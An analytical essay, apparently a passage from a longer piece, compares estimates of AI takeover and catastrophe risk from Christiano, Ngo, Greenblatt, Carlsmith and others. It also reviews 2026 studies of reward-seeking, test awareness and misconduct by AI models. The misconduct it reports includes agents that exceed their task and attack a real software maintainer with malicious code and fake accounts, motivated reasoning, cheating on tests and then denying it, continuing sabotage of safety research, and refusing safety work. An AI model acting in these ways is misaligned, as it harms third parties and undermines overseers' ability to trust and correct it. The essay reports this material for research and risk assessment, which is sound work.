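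The length of the useful period also matters. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes humans obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance it would last only about a month. In 2023 he told Patel he was about 50–50 on whether a software-only intelligence explosion was possible, in which AI systems would keep improving AI software at an increasing pace without needing more hardware. A fast explosion would leave much less time for alignment research.

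Christiano described his disagreements with Yudkowsky as "mostly stated without argument", so the reply is a better guide to what he believed than to why he believed it. I think it works well as a case against being nearly certain of disaster, but it's much less useful for deciding whether the risk is 5 percent or 40 percent. Christiano concluded that people mostly don't know how hard the problem is, and that they might well fail to solve it even if it turns out to be easy.

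### Whether companies would fix the problem anyway

Christiano hoped that commercial pressure might be enough to prevent takeover. He told Patel that some degree of alignment makes AI much more usable, and that if alignment were bad enough, people wouldn't build AI systems at all.

This seems to conflict with his reply to Yudkowsky, where he wrote that companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. The two views are consistent if he was unsure how hard the problem is. Customers will complain when they catch a system inflating its reports, and the developer will fix it, but they won't complain about a system that is honest only while someone is checking. Commercial pressure is enough if the fixes for visible faults also remove the hidden ones, and Christiano didn't know whether they would.

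Christiano expected some warning. In a written debate in December 2022, he said researchers could "almost certainly" study reward-seeking in the laboratory before it became catastrophic. He gave better than even odds that they could do the same for deceptive alignment, if it turned out to be a problem. He guessed that concern would delay AI development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle. In his median scenario for a bad outcome, he expected a delay of one to two years.

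But people could respond badly to a warning. In his February 2023 talk, Christiano predicted that people would keep building language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family. He also worried that they would respond to each incident by training AI systems not to repeat it. A system might learn from this that small acts of defiance fail and that it should wait for a chance at a big one.

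These arguments make it reasonable to be very unsure whether takeover would happen if nobody tried to prevent it, which fits Christiano's 50 percent figure for that case. They don't lead to 15 percent in particular, because the drop from 50 to 15 is his judgment of how well people would respond. Someone could accept every step of the failure story and still give 5 percent, or 40, depending on their faith in companies and governments.

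### Takeover by AI that other AI builds

In the simplest case covered by the 7 percent, people build aligned systems and ask them to design the next generation, and those systems try their best but get the design wrong.

An aligned AI system could still build a misaligned successor. Christiano told Filan that an aligned system is one that is *trying* to do what people want. That doesn't make it good at every job, just as a loyal employee can still design a bad bridge. An aligned system that builds a smarter one would face much the same difficulty its human developers faced in working out whether the new system was honest or only seemed to be.

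The wording of the 7 percent estimate also covers a less happy case, in which the first systems were never aligned but had no opportunity to take over. Christiano didn't say how the 7 points divide between the two cases.

With AI speeding up change of every kind, many generations of AI could follow one another quickly. Christiano told Filan that the dangers of that period would in a sense be "the risks of the civilization that we become", a civilization run largely by AI systems. He said that blaming those dangers on today's AI developers would be a bit like blaming a nuclear war on the industrial revolution. He added that he didn't normally think that far ahead.

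Christiano's opponent in the December 2022 debate argued that a well-behaved AI system could still become part of a larger system that nobody had aligned. Christiano replied that when people and their AI assistants evaluate a system's plans, they should also consider how those plans would affect alignment later. If a dangerous successor gets through, either that evaluation failed or the first system already had a problem.

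That makes later takeovers seem less likely, because capable and aligned systems would be looking for the danger and could warn people about it. It's less reassuring if people can ignore the warning. A company whose AI system advises it to wait might lose its market to a company that goes ahead, and countries at war would feel the same pressure more strongly. Christiano made this argument about human-built systems, and it seems to apply at least as well to their successors. He never explained why these considerations lead to 7 percent rather than 2 or 20, and he gave much less argument for that figure than for the 15 percent.

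## Why others give much higher or lower figures, or none

Christiano's arguments are compatible with a wide range of numbers, and people who have thought about AI for years have given estimates across that whole range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed a p(doom) of 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and about 20 percent from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, gave no figure but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

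It's hard to tell from a list like this how much these people disagree, because they may have different outcomes, dates and conditions in mind. Others have published enough detail to compare their estimates with the four parts of Christiano's 46 percent: 15 points for takeover by human-built systems, 7 for takeover by their successors, 9 for mass death without a takeover and 15 for other irreversible mistakes.

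### The case for near-certain disaster

The highest estimates usually depend on the claim that superintelligence is much easier to build than to align. The reader who put the chance of disaster at 95 percent or more if governance fails thought that a small team might be able to build one in secret within a few years, without massive resources. The same reader thought that aligning it would be far harder, and that many of the people trying to build it wouldn't realize this. On this view, caution at the leading companies would delay disaster only a little.

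That reader's 95 percent assumes that governance fails, so an overall forecast must also include the chance of that failure. The reader gave no firm number for this but wasn't optimistic, citing the world's response to COVID and the race between AI companies. If an adequate response would remove all the risk, the overall forecast would be about 48 percent with even odds of such a response, and about 86 percent with a one in ten chance.

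Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals themselves, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will pursue once it is more capable.

Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Humans ended up wanting sweet food and sex instead, and once they were clever enough, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A model selected for helpful answers might likewise end up with a goal that merely coincided with helpfulness in training. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live. People would also have to get alignment right the first time, because the real test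 of their methods would be on a system that could already kill everyone.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, Christiano's 15 percent chance that humans build an AI that takes over should be above 90 percent, and nearly every takeover would kill nearly everyone. His figures for war and dystopia would be close to zero, because AI would almost always take over first.

The analogy with evolution is good evidence that selection can produce wants nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that catastrophe is nearly certain, because developers can test a model, find a fault and retrain it, and evolution has no equivalent. How much this helps depends on whether developers can find the dangerous faults.

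Christiano told the reader who gave 95 percent that he was so far unpersuaded by arguments that takeover is "a very strong default". He had equally little sympathy for confidence either way about whether the problem would be real and hard to fix.

The reader who gave 80 to 90 percent was estimating a broader risk, that of an irreversibly bad future of any kind, and gave no breakdown. Greater worry about takeover could produce that figure by itself only if it were extreme. Doubling Christiano's takeover figure to 44 percent, while keeping the other dangers as likely as before in futures without a takeover, gives a total of about 61 percent. Reaching 80 percent from there would also require thinking the other dangers about twice as likely as he did.

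### Ngo's breakdown and two figures from 2026

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, posted his own quick estimates under Christiano's post. He first set aside 33 percent for the possibility that events wouldn't fit any of his categories. He called this *Knightian uncertainty*, a term named after the economist Frank Knight for uncertainty that can't be expressed as odds.

Ngo gave a tenth of the remaining 67 points, or 6.7 points, to catastrophes from misuse, because he expected AI to be very good at designing weapons. That left 60.3 points. He then gave 60 percent odds that people would solve alignment before AI systems became able to take over the world and did so, and 40 percent odds that takeover would come first. That works out to about 36 points for a good outcome and 24 for takeover. Takeover and misuse together come to about 31 points.

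| Outcome | Christiano | Ngo | Ngo without the unknown third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 24% | 36% |
| Other irreversible disaster | 24% | 7% | 10% |
| None of these | 54% | 36% | 54% |
| Doesn't fit the categories | – | 33% | – |

The last column, which Ngo didn't publish, divides the unknown third among the other outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. This brings his total for disaster to 46 percent, the same as Christiano's, but takeover makes up more than three-quarters of Ngo's total and just under half of Christiano's.

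Ngo noticed how similar many of the numbers were, and guessed that this mostly reflected "the uninformativeness of explicit credences in this domain". People who think a danger is serious, but have little idea how likely it is, will tend to say around 20 or 30 percent whatever their reasons. The table supports his guess, because the two men agree on the total but differ by a factor of more than two on the dangers other than takeover. Their matching totals are therefore poor evidence that either is right.

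In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo recommends that people who give such a number also say that it would change under a different view of Knightian uncertainty. Christiano set aside no probability for outcomes outside his categories, although one of them, ruining the future in "some other way", can cover almost anything.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave a higher figure in 2026. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how likely it was, across all scenarios, that something the two of them would recognize as a takeover would happen by 2040. Greenblatt said maybe 35 or 40 percent.

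His figure is for a takeover by 2040, and it doesn't assume that anyone builds powerful AI. He guessed that AI would beat humans at every job by around 2033, but with a lot of uncertainty, so his estimate includes futures where this hasn't happened by 2040. If he gave a 75 percent chance that powerful AI arrives early enough for a takeover by then, his chance of takeover given powerful AI would be about 50 percent, more than twice Christiano's 22.

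Greenblatt's main scenario is an extreme version of reward-seeking that develops in much the same way Christiano described. As developers train against the cheating they catch, incidents become rarer but more serious. Eventually, large teams of AI systems find that taking over is the most reliable way to score well.

Greenblatt also had some evidence that different systems could share a fault, which Christiano's argument requires but he didn't provide. Greenblatt reported that Google DeepMind found its models kept expressing despair over their failures. The tendency came from data used early in training, and it persisted even after researchers removed every example that looked depressed. Data from one model can therefore pass a trait to the next in a form that people don't recognize.

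Patel objected that smaller disasters would come first, perhaps an AI system killing a thousand people to raise quarterly profits, and that society would then insist on a real solution. Greenblatt thought this was possible, but he could also easily imagine the United States and China carrying on because each feared the other, or companies suppressing the symptoms and believing they had fixed the underlying fault. He thought the problem could be "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged in practice". Patel ended the conversation more worried about reward-seeking but still not convinced that takeover was very likely.

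Leaders in AI safety gave a median of 25 percent for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" in a February 2026 survey. The 59 respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting on threats to humanity's survival. The question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that killed everyone would count. The closest match in Christiano's figures is his 31 percent for takeover or mass death, although that covers only about ten years and assumes powerful AI.

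Individual answers varied widely around the median, from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people gave 70 or more. Some respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today were gone. The organizers had invited people who already worked on these risks, so the survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

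### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

A common way to reach a lower figure is to list everything that has to happen before a catastrophe and multiply the probabilities. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021). He estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened.

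| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It's much harder to build ones that won't seek power against people's wishes than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use do seek power, causing over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
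| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Part of the gap between Carlsmith's 5 percent and Christiano's 22 comes from the 65 percent in the first row, since Christiano assumes that someone builds powerful AI. Without that row, Carlsmith's product is about 8 percent. Dividing his revised figure by the same 65 percent gives more than 15 percent, in line with Christiano's estimate for human-built systems. Carlsmith's argument also leaves out people misusing AI that obeys them, so it gives no reason to change the 24 points for non-takeover harms.

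This method's main strength is that it shows how many chances people have to prevent the catastrophe. Carlsmith expected quite a few smaller failures first, and developers would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. Even that much damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be far less severe than humanity losing power.

But multiplying can also mislead. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the answer. When they judge a later step, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. And the catastrophe could come about even if one of the steps is false. Carlsmith raised all of these worries himself. He tried a version with only three steps and again got about 5 percent, though by then he was used to thinking about the original six. When a critic pressed him about catastrophes that bypass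 his steps, he replied that he thought they made up no more than about half of the risk, which would at most roughly double the 5 percent.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected to Carlsmith's framing. Carlsmith had asked how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe, but Lifland thought it better to ask how likely they are to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This makes the risk look larger, because safety then requires many steps to go right.

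Other reviewers put their own numbers into the framework. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 percent, or about 4 after correcting one step he thought he had underestimated. Soares got at least 77 percent with a shorter list of steps. He gave 85 percent for the technology arriving by 2070, 95 percent for alignment being the harder task, and 95 percent for catastrophe after that. According to the essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, the reviewers' results differed by a factor of about a million. The framework doesn't bring people's answers together, though it is useful for finding the step on which two people disagree.

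*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tries. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the paper multiplies the chances of failure to get the probability of destruction.

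They work through the estimates of several imaginary people. The table adds what each person's estimates imply if extremely powerful AI is built, leaving out the two outcomes in which it is never built.

| Imaginary person | Chance of each way succeeding, in the order above | Humanity is destroyed | Same, given extremely powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
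| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 81% |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5 percent, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence. To go below 5 percent, someone who thinks there's an 80 percent chance that extremely powerful AI never arrives must still be more than 75 percent sure that people would survive it if it did.

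The moderate optimist's 25 percent is close to Christiano's 22 percent, but this may be a coincidence, since multiplying any two 50 percent chances gives 25 percent. The two figures also cover different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction, and people losing control over their own lives, but not a world in which AI systems rule while people run their private lives, which Christiano would call a takeover.

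They also consider the next few thousand years, over which small risks add up. If oversight failed once in a thousand years on average, the chance of failure would be about 1 percent over Christiano's ten years and 63 percent over a thousand. A person could therefore put the risk in the first decade far lower than Christiano does and still, without contradiction, expect disaster eventually.

### Skeptics of takeover and extinction

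Philosophers have also questioned whether AI systems would seek to take over. The usual argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees that power is useful but denies that this is enough to show AI systems would take over. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The takeover argument works only if AI systems value power so much, and everything else so little, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

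Thorstad accepts that training will give systems somewhat wrong goals. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The known examples of badly wrong goals mostly come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. Language models understand much more. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

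If he is right, both of Christiano's takeover figures should be lower, because successor systems would need the same extreme indifference. His point about degree is good, and people who warn of takeover often give it little attention. The GPT-4o example is much less convincing. It shows that the model can identify what people consider right, but a reward-seeking system could do that too and would give the same answer, because that answer scores well.

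Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, have given some of the lowest estimates. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for the participating AI experts. Christiano's closest estimate is an 11 percent chance that most people die because of a takeover, though that includes catastrophes with many survivors and assumes powerful AI is built.

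A low starting point makes sense because humans live almost everywhere and are hard to wipe out completely, and because most past predictions of the end of the world were baseless. But the same forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

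This is a reason to distrust a low figure to the extent that it relied on powerful AI being far away. It's much weaker evidence against the view that powerful AI would be unlikely to kill everyone, because a forecaster could be right about that even after completely misjudging the pace of AI progress.

### Whether to give a number at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of AI extinction because they are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no past cases to count and no theory from which to calculate a probability, as they can from physics for asteroid impacts. They have to rely on personal judgment, and a good record on elections may not carry over to a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a forecaster's hunch an inadequate basis for policy because governments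 owe people reasons for restricting their freedom.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of machine learning, gives 10 to 20 percent. He largely agrees about the source of such numbers, saying in remarks that Axios quoted that anyone who offers one is "just giving you their gut feeling".

The usual reply is that people who must decide can't avoid probabilities. Suppose a safety rule would prevent one in ten takeovers, and its drawbacks are as bad as a 0.2 percent chance of a takeover. The rule is worth having if the risk of takeover is above 2 percent. A government that considers these facts and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 2 percent, whether or not any official has written down a number.

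That reply seems right, but it supports published estimates less than it first appears. The 2 percent threshold comes from the rule's costs and benefits, so nobody needs a p(doom) to calculate it. People who put the risk at 5 percent and at 50 percent should both support the rule, so their disagreement wouldn't affect this decision. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that nobody knows how many takeovers the rule would prevent.

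Giving numbers can also help people see that they disagree. Carlsmith gave his mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" is so vague. For example, when Christiano summed up his view in words, including his concern about disasters other than takeover, Ngo replied that he agreed with all of it. Yet Christiano had given 24 percentage points to those other disasters and Ngo only 7.

### Three disagreements behind the figures

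Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether safety efforts will work. Soares expects people to respond so incompetently that they could fail even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Carlsmith thinks serious incidents could lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, which might be enough to avert catastrophe. Christiano's estimate also depends heavily on safety efforts. If the chance of takeover by human-built systems were 50 percent, as he expected with no effort to prevent it, and the other dangers stayed as likely as before in the remaining cases, his 46 percent total would rise to about 68 percent.

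People also disagree about whether a takeover would kill most of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would kill everyone, while Ngo pictured many humans living reasonable lives in about half of his takeover scenarios. This disagreement doesn't affect Christiano's 46 percent, which includes every takeover. But it could move his 20 percent for mass death as low as 9 percent, if no takeover killed most people within ten years, or as high as 31 percent, if every takeover did.

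The remaining dispute is over how well the world would recover from other shocks, such as a terrible war or a dictatorship backed by AI. Ngo thinks the world is very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano's figures imply a 31 percent chance of irreversible disaster if there is no AI takeover. Replacing that with the 10 percent Ngo gave for misuse would lower Christiano's total from 46 to about 30 percent, with his takeover estimate still at 22 percent.

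## Evidence on whether safety efforts prevent takeover

Christiano's 15 percent for takeover by human-built systems can be read as the product of two guesses. He gave a 50 percent chance of takeover if nobody tried to prevent one, and his figures imply a 30 percent chance that the efforts he expected would fail. Evidence can change either guess. The 15 percent would rise to 25 if efforts stopped only half of the takeovers that would otherwise happen, and fall to 5 if they stopped nine in ten.

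Christiano had said he didn't know whether deceptive alignment happens, whether models that are honest about easy questions stay honest about hard ones, or how much useful work AI does before it can take over. By late 2026 there was evidence on each question, though much less on the third, and all of it came from systems too weak to take over.

### Reward-seeking during training

A deceptive model is hard to detect because it behaves well in training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect for the same reason. As long as the scores reward what developers want, a model that seeks high scores behaves like one that tries to do what developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its scores.

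The researchers used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its abilities. They wrote thousands of fake memos, news articles and blog posts about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. In one set, the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. A second set reversed the preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared how the two behaved. They didn't put the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might have recognized that as a test.

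Most of the preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. In a more serious case, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and it had to break the promise to complete a coding task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
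|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy's honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought would score well, like that of the pump company that reports honestly only while the owners are likely to catch it cheating. It hadn't simply become dishonest, since it kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty. Across 14 coding tests that used the trivial preferences, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, though more on some tests than others.

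These copies had no safety training, so the experiment is better evidence about Christiano's 50 percent chance of takeover without prevention efforts than about how many takeovers those efforts would prevent. Højmark and colleagues argue that the usual safety training may not help much, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks, which leaves training nothing to correct. On their reasoning, both of Christiano's guesses were too optimistic. If the chance without effort were 60 percent and efforts prevented six in ten takeovers, his 15 percent estimate would rise to 24 percent.

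Christiano had less reason to change his views because of this result, since he already expected that researchers could study reward-seeking in the laboratory. The finding should matter more to someone who shares Thorstad's view that most known examples of badly wrong goals come from very simple systems. But the experiment covered only coding tasks, and a model that changes its quotation marks to get a higher score may not try to take control of the grader.

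Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning. Working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that scores well on many tasks, so further training makes a model more likely to discover and rely on it. If they are right, varied training should favor reward-seeking over tricks that work on only one task.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model practices one task 1,000 times. A trick that works only on that task can help 1,000 times, and so can working out what the grader rewards. If the model instead practices 100 tasks 10 times each, the trick can help only 10 times, while working out what the grader rewards can still help 1,000 times.

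Developers want varied training because it makes models more widely useful, so this argument is a reason to raise the 15 percent. But trying to do what people want is also a general strategy, and it scores equally well wherever the grader is accurate. How much to raise the figure therefore depends on how often graders reward the wrong thing, and developers can make those errors less common.

None of this evidence shows that deceptive alignment happens. Højmark and colleagues' measure would detect a deceptively aligned model, which pursues high scores to protect some other goal, but it would also detect a model that pursues high scores for their own sake.

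Anthropic has argued that its own models probably have no such hidden goal. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" as very unlikely, citing the company's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the details of its training process and its tests of the models' behavior. Anthropic thinks each of these grounds alone would make such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

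Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. These are only partly independent, because a model that hid its goals well could distort the test results, and earlier models could have done the same. The argument should still lower the estimate for anyone who expected current models to have many hidden goals. It is less reassuring about systems able to take over, since the report lists the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

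### What models say and what they do

The most detailed evidence on honesty comes from a July 2026 test of how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted nine such runs out of 43 for its model Claude Mythos 5.

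In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) said this caused no real-world harm. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behavior severe.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode offline to find out whether this was an honest mistake (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

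After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with the evidence of harm from 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, the attacks fell to 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

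Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of the kind people write for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported continuing the attack, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers called this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably in the service of finishing the task.

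Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they didn't have the details of that training. If they are right, the 15 percent should go up, because a developer who relied on the model's answers would have thought it safer than it was. The result doesn't quite match Christiano's unknown, which is about questions whose answers people can't check. Here people knew the right answer, and the model could often give it too.

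In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt said that most of the misbehavior he sees occurs when he pushes models to the limit of their abilities. He said that a model's best strategy on an easy task is usually to do it well, but on a very hard one it may eventually cheat and pretend that it succeeded, even with clear instructions not to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five leading models cheated in a separate AISI test of cheating on hacking tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

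By Greenblatt's reasoning, this should raise the 15 percent, because people will want to use AI for alignment research at the limit of the AI's abilities. Patel replied that a teenager given an impossible job might also bluff, so the problem may partly be a lack of ability. If he is right, part of the problem will disappear as models improve.

Serious incidents also seem to be rare. After four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from testing and training. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search found those four cases again and nothing similar or worse.

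This should lower the estimate for anyone who thought such behavior was common. But the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, so it wouldn't have found a model that quietly did bad research. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases. And if Christiano is right that a system would have no reason to attempt a takeover until it could succeed, a low rate of attempts today is weak evidence of what systems will do once they can succeed.

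### Newer models and awareness of tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| **OpenAI** | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
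| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while the rate at OpenAI rose from one model to the next. If better training caused the drop at Anthropic, the drop is the best evidence here that safety efforts work, and the 15 percent estimate should be lower.

But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognizing the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

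When the newer Anthropic models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside their task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks. The 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had thought the targets were real.

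An example with invented numbers shows how much test awareness matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model would misbehave when it could get away with it. A well-behaved model would pass the developer's test 95 percent of the time. If a badly behaved model would pass only 30 percent of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate from 30 percent to about 12 percent. If the badly behaved model usually recognizes the test and so passes 90 percent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 29 percent.

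Mythos 5's history is a reason for caution about such tests. Before the July incident, Anthropic had found the model's behavior roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and rated its alignment risk "very low" in its system card (Anthropic, 2026). In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Both assessments could be accurate, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and was looking for one particular kind of misconduct, but the earlier one did not reveal this large and important difference.

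Patel objected that if better scores can always mean that models are hiding misbehavior better, no evidence could count against the fear of takeover. Greenblatt answered that better scores are some evidence of improvement and that worse ones would worry him more. He said that events since 2025 had roughly matched his forecast of rarer but more extreme misbehavior, except for a recent increase he hadn't expected. By his reasoning, the increase should raise the 15 percent, but it came from a few models over a few months.

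### AI systems as alignment researchers

Christiano hoped that AI would do a lot of useful alignment research before it became able to take over. Greenblatt told Patel that AI systems could already match mediocre researchers in machine learning, but that mediocre researchers don't help much. The systems still lacked much of the intuition that good researchers have about which experiments and training methods will work, though he thought they were improving.

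By Christiano's reasoning, the 15 percent should fall a little, because AI systems are becoming useful researchers while still too weak to take over. But Greenblatt was talking about machine learning in general, where a system can often try something, check the score and try again. The most dangerous alignment failures may be ones that nobody knows how to measure.

AI systems may also fail to reject one another's bad work. When Greenblatt had groups of them work on a machine learning project, they sometimes settled on a scheme that didn't really do what he wanted. One system had cheated, and the others built on its result.

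This is one researcher's experience, so it can't show how common the problem is. It still weakens the case for lowering the 15 percent, because Christiano's plan depends on telling good alignment research from bad, and people would want AI to do some of that checking.

Greenblatt described what could go wrong if this continues. Companies can train AI on work that is easy to check, so research that makes AI more capable moves quickly, but making AI safe depends more on subtle judgments that are hard to check. AIs that do research carelessly might then build successors that are worse aligned and better at hiding problems, while competition keeps anyone from stopping. He could also imagine the first AI researchers being careful and well aligned, and each generation making the next one more so.

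The good outcome requires AI systems that don't undermine the research. AISI tested this by giving models safety research tasks in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. Other earlier models had often refused to help with safety research, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did. AISI advised caution about these results because models increasingly recognize tests and its scenarios covered few kinds of misbehavior. A sabotage rate of a few percent would matter most in work that people can't check, but it would also give people many chances to catch a saboteur before AI ran most of the research.

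Greenblatt expected AI to automate all AI research around 2030 or 2031, which would leave several years of useful help. But he thought the following year might bring as much progress as four or five years at the current pace. If so, people would have far less time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrived.

### Results that would change the estimate

Repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment on the same model before and after safety training would test Christiano's second guess more directly. If safety training cut the 78-point gap to a few points, and the gap stayed small as models became more capable, that would be good evidence that developers can remove reward-seeking. Greenblatt and others who expect training to hide the problem should then lower their estimates. If the gap stayed large while scores on ordinary safety tests improved, Christiano should expect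 safety efforts to prevent fewer takeovers. Lowering his guess from seven in ten to three in ten would raise his 15 percent estimate to 35 percent.

Researchers could settle the disagreement over Anthropic's newer models by observing them in work that the models can't distinguish from a real job, with safeguards to prevent harm. If the models still almost never attacked outsiders, the case that better training explains the progress would be much stronger. If they attacked nearly as often as Mythos 5, most of the apparent progress would have come from recognizing tests.

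One clear case of deceptive alignment that nobody planted would show that it happens. Failing to find a case would be informative only if the same search reliably found hidden goals that researchers had planted. Højmark and colleagues checked their own method in this way, by training models to please a known party and confirming that the method identified that party.

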